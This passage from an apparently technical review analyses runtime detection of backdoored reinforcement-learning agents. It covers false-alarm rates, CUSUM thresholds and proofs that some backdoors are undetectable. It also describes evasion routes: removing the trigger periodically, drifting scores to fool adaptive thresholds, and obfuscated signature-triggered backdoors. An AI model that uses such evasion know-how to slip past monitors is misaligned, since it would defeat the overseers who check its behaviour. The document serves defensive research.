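A user needs to know whether the model learns normal behavior from the suspect policy itself or from other policies, but Guo and Huang's descriptions differ. In the introduction, they say they build the model from the suspect policy's normal episodes, and in the method section they likewise refer to the "target agent." In the experimental setup, however, they say that none of the tested policies supplied data for the model. In an appendix, they add that they ran both benign and backdoored policies and split the resulting episodes into training and test sets.

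If the model learns from the suspect policy, the test matches a defender's usual position. If it learns from other policies, the good results would be more impressive in one respect, because a detector fitted to one agent's behavior would have worked on another's. But the defender would need trustworthy policies for the same task. If the training set included backdoored policies, it also matters whether their triggers were off. Guo and Huang say that the methods they compared with had no access to the trigger, but they don't explicitly say that the trigger was absent from the episodes in their own training set.

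The benign test pairs seem to come from benign policies and the triggered pairs from backdoored ones, so some of the separation could reflect general differences between the policies rather than the trigger. The separate-rule tests provide some evidence against this, because in those tests the agent behaves exactly like the clean policy until the trigger appears, and PolicyGuard's scores were slightly higher. A direct check would compare clean and triggered steps from the same backdoored policy.

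### Missed steps, noise and delay

Guo and Huang report error rates at a fixed threshold for only one attack, Rathbun and colleagues' Q-Incept. This attack alters the training records so that, where an action had good results, the agent appears to have seen the trigger and taken the attacker's chosen action.

| Game | AUROC | Triggered steps flagged | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
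| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

PolicyGuard missed between a fifth and a quarter of the triggered steps. An attack usually lasts for several steps, so the detector has more than one chance to catch it. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss all of the first four steps of an attack in Pong 0.4% of the time, but the real rate is probably higher because consecutive steps look alike and share most of their history.

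PolicyGuard's false alarm rate of about 10% per step means about 20 false alarms in a clean 200-step episode, yet Guo and Huang describe it as "rarely raising false alarms" in the conference's summary for general readers. They don't explain how they chose the threshold, so it is unclear whether a defender with only clean data could choose the same one.

When Guo and Huang added random noise to every state, PolicyGuard remained effective up to a magnitude of 0.2, and its performance then dropped sharply. Noise affected it less in Pong and Breakout than in the two robot contests. Guo and Huang suggest that this is because the convolutional networks that process the screens are less sensitive to noise than the ordinary networks that process the robots' measurements. They ran all the tests in simulation and acknowledge that real sensors may behave differently.

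PolicyGuard was about 9% faster than SHINE and slightly slower than STRIP and SCALE-UP. Much of its computation comes from the attached endings. Scoring step 50 of a 200-step episode takes 9,600 updates of the recurrent network, because each of the 64 endings is 150 steps long. A computer can process the endings in parallel, and later steps need fewer updates. Many Atari games last much longer than the 200-step limit, and Guo and Huang don't explain how the detector would score steps beyond it.

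They also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to keep its uncertainty low. These attacks either lost much of their effect or remained detectable.

### Rare but harmless states

The posterior variance measures how unfamiliar a step is, not how dangerous it is. In the one-dimensional example, a step at x = 3 has a variance of 1.00 whether an attacker caused it or the ball took an unusual bounce.

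More clean data would help only if the model could use it. With 600 inducing points for 4 million steps, each point represents about 6,700 steps on average. A harmless situation that occurs once in 100,000 steps would appear about 40 times in the data, but it might still have no inducing point nearby. Guo and Huang don't report which clean steps their detector flagged. If the false alarms came from a few rare situations, a defender could record more of those situations and add inducing points to cover them.

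PolicyGuard could also miss a trigger. Training teaches the encoder to keep whatever helps it predict the final reward in clean play, which doesn't include patterns that never appear there. The encoder could therefore give a triggered screen almost the same encoding as a clean one. This is more likely if the agent earns nearly the same reward in every clean episode, because the encoder then has little to learn from. The patches of random pixels evidently did affect the encoding, but Guo and Huang didn't test an in-distribution trigger such as a missing tile or a lava cross. PolicyGuard might still catch the lava cross, because walking into lava is unusual in clean play even if the screen looks ordinary.

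PolicyGuard only raises an alarm. Guo and Huang suggest that an operator could respond with a safe default action, but defaults often work badly in rare situations. When a car swerves around a fallen tree, the view and the action are both unusual, and both could raise the score. If the operator's default were to cancel the swerve and brake in a straight line, it could make the car hit the tree.

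## False alarms and the limits of online detection

How often false alarms do harm depends on the detector's false positive rate, how many readings it checks and what happens after each alarm. Most published error rates look less reassuring when a defender considers all three factors.

### How many alarms are real

The best activation detector by Vyas and colleagues flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger. In 1,000 episodes, the detector would raise on average 0.92 correct alarms and 30 false ones. If q is the share of episodes with a trigger, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

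qT / (qT + (1 − q)F)

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 92% of triggered episodes but also flags 3% of clean ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is then 0.00092 / (0.00092 + 0.02997), or about 3%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one clean episode in 1,100. BehaviorGuard caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes in competitive games with a false positive rate of 1%, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct if triggers were equally rare.

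If the activation detector doesn't flag an episode, the chance that the episode contains a trigger is about one in 12,000, down from one in 1,000 before the detector runs.

A test with as many triggered cases as clean ones understates the share of alarms that would be false when triggers are rare. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Guo and Huang report for PolicyGuard in Pong, 88% of the flagged steps in a balanced test would be triggered. If only one step in 1,000 were triggered, 0.7% of the flagged steps would be.

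The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a defender has no good way to measure the real figure. If the policy has no backdoor, every alarm is false. If it has one, the attacker decides when to use it, and may wait for months and use it once.

### From steps to episodes

PolicyGuard would raise about 20 false alarms in a clean 200-step episode. Suppose a defender wants a false alarm in only 1% of such episodes. If p is the false positive rate per step and the steps are independent, an episode passes without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.99 gives

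p = 1 − 0.99^(1/200) ≈ 0.00005

or one step in 20,000. PolicyGuard's rate of about 10% is 2,000 times as high.

A stricter threshold would lower the false positive rate but miss more attacks, and Guo and Huang's figures limit how good the result could be. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. For the Q-Incept attack in Pong, this area is 0.843, and the curve has one known point, at 10.1% false positives and 75.3% detection. The area under straight lines joining that point to the bottom left and top right corners is already 0.826.

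That leaves an area of 0.017. If the curve has the usual shape, a detection rate of y with almost no false positives would add at least 0.101 × y / 2 to the area, so y can't be more than about 34%. The same calculation for Breakout gives a limit of 30%. At one false alarm per 20,000 steps, PolicyGuard would therefore catch at most about a third of triggered steps, and perhaps far fewer. It would still have several chances to detect a long attack.

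False alarms are more frequent with fast controllers. ORAN-DEFEND's alarm goes off on about one clean reading in 100. For a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds, that means about one false alarm a second, or 86,400 a day. To reduce this to one a day, the operator would need a threshold that only one clean reading in 8.6 million exceeds.

### Flags that come in runs

BehaviorGuard flags about 5% of clean steps but waits for five flagged steps in a row before it replaces anything. If flags on clean steps were independent, the probability that five given steps were all flagged would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, and about one clean 200-step episode in 17,000 would contain such a run.

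Steps in a real run are not independent. The Breakout agent observes the four latest screens, so each observation shares three screens with the one before. The situation that causes an unusual output also tends to last. For example, a ball traveling at an odd angle keeps going until it hits something.

Suppose 5% of clean steps are still flagged, but a flagged step has an 80% chance of being followed by another flagged step. The probability that five given consecutive steps are all flagged is then 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, which is 65,000 times as high as before. A clean 200-step episode would contain an average of 0.8 runs of at least five flags, and the correction would be active on about four of its steps. Yu and colleagues found almost no loss in clean play, so any false corrections evidently did little damage in their tests.

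If a detector raises an alarm on every flagged step, clustering reduces the number of episodes with false alarms, because the same number of false flags falls in fewer episodes. For example, if false flags come in runs of five on average, a false-flag rate of 0.00005 per step affects only about 0.2% of 200-step episodes, compared with about 1% without clustering. A defender therefore needs to know how the flags cluster to convert a per-step rate into a per-episode rate or a rate of five-flag runs.

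### How much clean data a threshold needs

To find a threshold that one clean step in 20,000 exceeds, the defender needs enough clean steps for several to exceed it. In 200,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, about ten will. Even if the steps are independent, a count of ten typically varies by about a third by chance. Reducing that variation to a tenth of the count takes 2 million steps. If flags cluster, the defender needs more steps for the same precision, because five flags from one odd moment carry little more information than one.

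A simpler method is to record the highest score in each clean episode and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. This directly controls the false alarm rate per episode, regardless of how the steps within an episode depend on one another. The episodes themselves must be independent and resemble those the agent will meet in deployment.

With 299 clean episodes, the defender can use the highest score as the threshold and be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 1% per episode. If the true rate were higher, the chance that none of the 299 episodes exceeded the threshold would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes. Vyas and colleagues recorded 10,000, which would be plenty if they reserved some for the threshold and used only the rest to set the neurons' normal ranges.

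Keeping episodes apart matters because a detector fits the data it has learned from better than new data. Uddin and colleagues describe ORAN-DEFEND as using the same clean readings to estimate the safe subspace and set the alarm threshold. With 2,048 readings and 20 directions, this reuse probably has little effect. But if an operator had only eight readings and kept all seven directions in which they vary, the projection would reproduce all eight exactly, the threshold would be zero, and almost every new reading would raise an alarm.

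### Adding up weak evidence

A rule that waits for five flags discards information. A score just below the threshold counts for nothing, and one normal step resets the count. Sequential change detection instead adds up the evidence over time. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − c)

Here Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and c is a constant. The sum rises when Aₜ is above c, falls when it is below c, and never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

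Suppose clean scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and triggered scores average 0.7. The two groups overlap too much for any single score to be conclusive. The following table uses a standard approximation that treats the scores as independent:

| Constant c | Threshold | Average delay in detecting a trigger | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 steps | 100 steps |
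| 0.5 | 4 | 20 steps | 400 steps |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 steps | 285 steps |
| 0.6 | 2 | 20 steps | 44,000 steps |

If c equals the clean average, the sum drifts upward by chance even in clean play. If c is halfway between the clean and triggered averages, the sum tends to fall in clean play, and doubling the delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. But setting c this way requires the defender to guess how far a trigger will raise the scores. If triggered scores averaged only 0.58, a detector with c = 0.6 might take a very long time to respond.

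*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to detecting when an agent is in unfamiliar conditions. Its detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a case from the rest, then scores how unusual these statistics are. The version with CUSUM, DEXTER+C, sets c to the clean average and bases its threshold on the maxima of clean episodes, with a target of false alarms in 1% of them.

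The published procedure probably misses its target false positive rate of 1%. It lets the sum fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment, so on the same scores the deployed sum is never lower than the calibration sum and is often higher. For independent scores, the false positive rate would be about 2%. Nasvytis and colleagues' main results include detection times but no measured false positive rate.

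They compared DEXTER+C with PEDM+C, which applies CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts the next state. These are average detection times in Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart:

| Change in the environment | PEDM+C | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise of medium strength becomes correlated over time | 133.0 steps | 13.1 steps |
| Minor change in body mass | 151.3 steps | 46.2 steps |
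| Severe change in body mass | 2.9 steps | 50.9 steps |

The correlated noise is no stronger than the noise the agent was trained with, so only the sequence of readings is unusual. In-distribution triggers, such as the blocks that keep a fixed position around a moving car, are also unusual only in their sequence. The prediction model was much faster when the change was severe enough to show in a single step, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They didn't test backdoors, and their anomalies lasted until the end of the episode, which gives a cumulative method more time to detect them than it would have with a brief trigger.

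CUSUM could also catch an attacker who evades BehaviorGuard by removing the trigger on every fifth step. In the numerical example with c = 0.6, every four triggered steps would raise the sum by a total of 0.4 and the fifth step would lower it by 0.1, so the sum would reach a threshold of 2 after about 33 steps.

A single false observation is harder for CUSUM to catch. With the same settings and a running sum of zero, CUSUM would raise an alarm only if that observation's score were above 2.6, more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. A defender could add a second alarm for extreme single scores and allow each alarm a false positive rate of 0.5% per episode.

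### What an alarm costs

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If 3% of alarms are correct, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a response to a correct alarm prevents at least 33 times as much harm as a needless response causes.

If each alarm handed control to a human driver, the driver would take over about 33 times for each real attack caught, at the activation detector's rates. Someone who has found the last 30 alarms to be false may well assume the next one is false too. The driver also needs time to understand the situation, but in the lava grid the trigger was in view for only about three steps.

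A safe stop works without human intervention. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a car that parks itself at the side of the road. But some systems have no safe stop. A robot in mid-stride falls over if its motors switch off, and a network controller has to keep dividing radio capacity even during an alarm. An attacker could also exploit safe stops by placing strange objects in front of cameras, which could halt a fleet of vehicles whether or not their policies contain a backdoor.

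A false alarm does less harm when the defense replaces only a single action, so more false alarms are acceptable. BehaviorGuard can flag 5% of clean steps because a wrong correction in an Atari game usually matters little, but on a road, one could cause a crash. The projection alters every observation, so it needs no alarms, but it halved the clean return in Yu and colleagues' tests.

A defender could use several thresholds with one detector. The system might record the episode for later study when a low threshold is crossed, slow the vehicle down at a higher one, and stop it only at a very high one.

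### When normal behavior changes

A threshold set on clean data gives the intended false alarm rate only if conditions in deployment match those in the data. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 3.89 standard deviations above the average flags one clean step in 20,000. If the steps are also independent, false alarms occur in 1% of 200-step episodes. If a new season, camera or opponent then raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about one clean step in 500, and false alarms occur in 32% of episodes.

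CUSUM is also prone to false alarms because it adds up small differences. In the example with c = 0.6 and a threshold of 2, a harmless rise in the clean average from 0.5 to 0.6 would shorten the time to a false alarm from about 44,000 steps to 100.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the detector's purpose. Nasvytis and colleagues want an alarm when dust on a robot's camera lens distorts its readings, because the agent may no longer be reliable. A defender looking only for triggers would count the same alarm as false.

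The defender can recalibrate, but new data from a live system may contain the trigger, as it did in Uddin and colleagues' experiment. A threshold that adjusts automatically is similarly vulnerable, because an attacker could raise the scores gradually until high scores look normal.

None of the papers on these detectors gives false-alarm figures from real deployments, though such figures would settle many of these questions. Vyas and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Guo and Huang all tested their detectors in simulation. Uddin and colleagues used recorded network data and left testing on a live network to future work.

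### When a trigger can be recognized

Better detectors could reduce some of these costs, and there is some theory on how good they could become. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyzed runtime detection for classifiers that label each input 0 or 1. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary classifier, f.
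2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier, f*, that disagrees with f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can read the whole classifier and draw more inputs from the distribution, but never sees f and f* side by side.

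The defense depends on the trigger being random. Suppose every allowed classifier outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could make f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see a normal classifier output 0, as it does on almost every input, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, the trigger is equally likely to be any input, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on it and f* has to output 1. The defender can reject any input that gets a 1, because a random input almost never does.

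With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the allowed classifiers. This measures how flexible they are: it is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by relearning the classifier. The defender labels a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs with the suspect classifier, uses them to predict the label of the input in question, and compares the prediction with the classifier's own label. A sample this small probably contains no inputs on which f and f* disagree. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

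Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits false alarms to 1% of clean inputs and missed triggers to about 2%. To lower the false-alarm limit to one in 20,000, the defender would need samples of 40 million inputs. The guarantee would then cover only backdoors that affect at most one input in 200 million.

A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is harder to find by testing, but its rarity helps the defender here because they can learn from larger samples without encountering it.

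### Detection with limited computing time

The general prediction method takes exponential time, so it is not a practical detector. Christiano and colleagues show that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of classifiers, a fast detector exists for that class. Detection sometimes takes much less computation than learning. For decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to count the questions used to classify the input.

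For example, suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Every input that follows the same paths as the trigger in both trees gets the same two conflicting labels. If the two paths had fewer than 40 questions in total, more than one input in 2⁴⁰ would follow both, exceeding the backdoor's limit. At least one path must therefore have 20 questions or more. In the original tree, a random input follows a path that long at most 0.1% of the time, because each endpoint at that depth receives at most one input in 2²⁰. The long path is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree. An alarm at 20 questions has a false positive rate of at most 0.1% and misses at most 0.1% of triggers.

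The activation detector by Vyas and colleagues similarly checks whether an input makes the network work in an unusual way. But a neural network has no simple equivalent of path length, so the proof doesn't apply to this detector.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect backdoors in polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are general enough to represent practically any fast computation. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, then obfuscates the program, scrambling it to hide how it works without changing its outputs. To make the backdoored version, the attacker uses a modified key that works everywhere except at the trigger, stores the opposite of the original output for the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

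The proof compares these two programs with a third, which uses the modified key but stores the correct output. This third program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation makes them indistinguishable to an efficient defender. Such a defender also can't detect a change in the stored output from correct to incorrect, because the modified key doesn't reveal what the output should be. An efficient defender who holds both the backdoored program and the trigger therefore does almost no better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would guess correctly almost every time, so the evidence is present, but extracting it takes too much computation for an efficient defender.

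*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who has the classifier but no suspicious input. In its example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company, which can secretly tell customers how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

In one of their constructions, the backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a digital signature for the rest and changes its output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor. This rules out a general guarantee for methods that search for triggers before deployment, such as Plan2Cleanse. The defender has an advantage at runtime because the attacker has to supply a valid signature. A defender who could read the program and recognize the signature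 check would know when an input passed it.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input. A defender who obtained one input both with and without the pattern could subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then check later inputs for it.

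Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a runtime defense that requires no detection. It averages the classifier's outputs over many slightly altered copies of the input, so small changes to the input barely affect the result. This works if the trigger is much smaller than the alterations. Larger alterations make the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can use a larger trigger.

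In Breakout, the ball covers only a few pixels, so moving it can change the screen less than adding a square trigger does. A policy smooth enough to ignore any change up to the size of the trigger would act almost the same wherever the ball was.

### From classifiers to agents

The impossibility result also applies to reinforcement learning, because an agent that makes a single decision in each episode is a classifier, so an efficient detector that worked for every policy would also work for every classifier. Good detectors may still exist for the policies that people train in practice, because ordinary training doesn't produce obfuscated programs. A vendor who builds the whole agent could try to produce one, though.

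The positive results are harder to transfer to agents because they assume a randomly drawn trigger, whereas an attacker chooses one that is easy to produce, such as a patch or a missing tile. A patch may never occur in the clean distribution, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, although a simple check of the input may be enough to detect it.

Relearning the classifier also assumes independent samples, but an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, and for a policy with memory the input is the whole history of the episode. A defender could still train several copies to imitate the policy on clean episodes, then compare their actions with the original's at each step. Imitation usually takes less computation than reinforcement learning, but the copies may disagree with the original wherever two actions are nearly equally good, and each disagreement could cause a false alarm.

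Many attacks on agents need the trigger for several steps, which gives the detector more than one input to judge. The game leaves out this advantage for the defender, and neither paper analyzes how much it helps or how much damage the agent does in the meantime.
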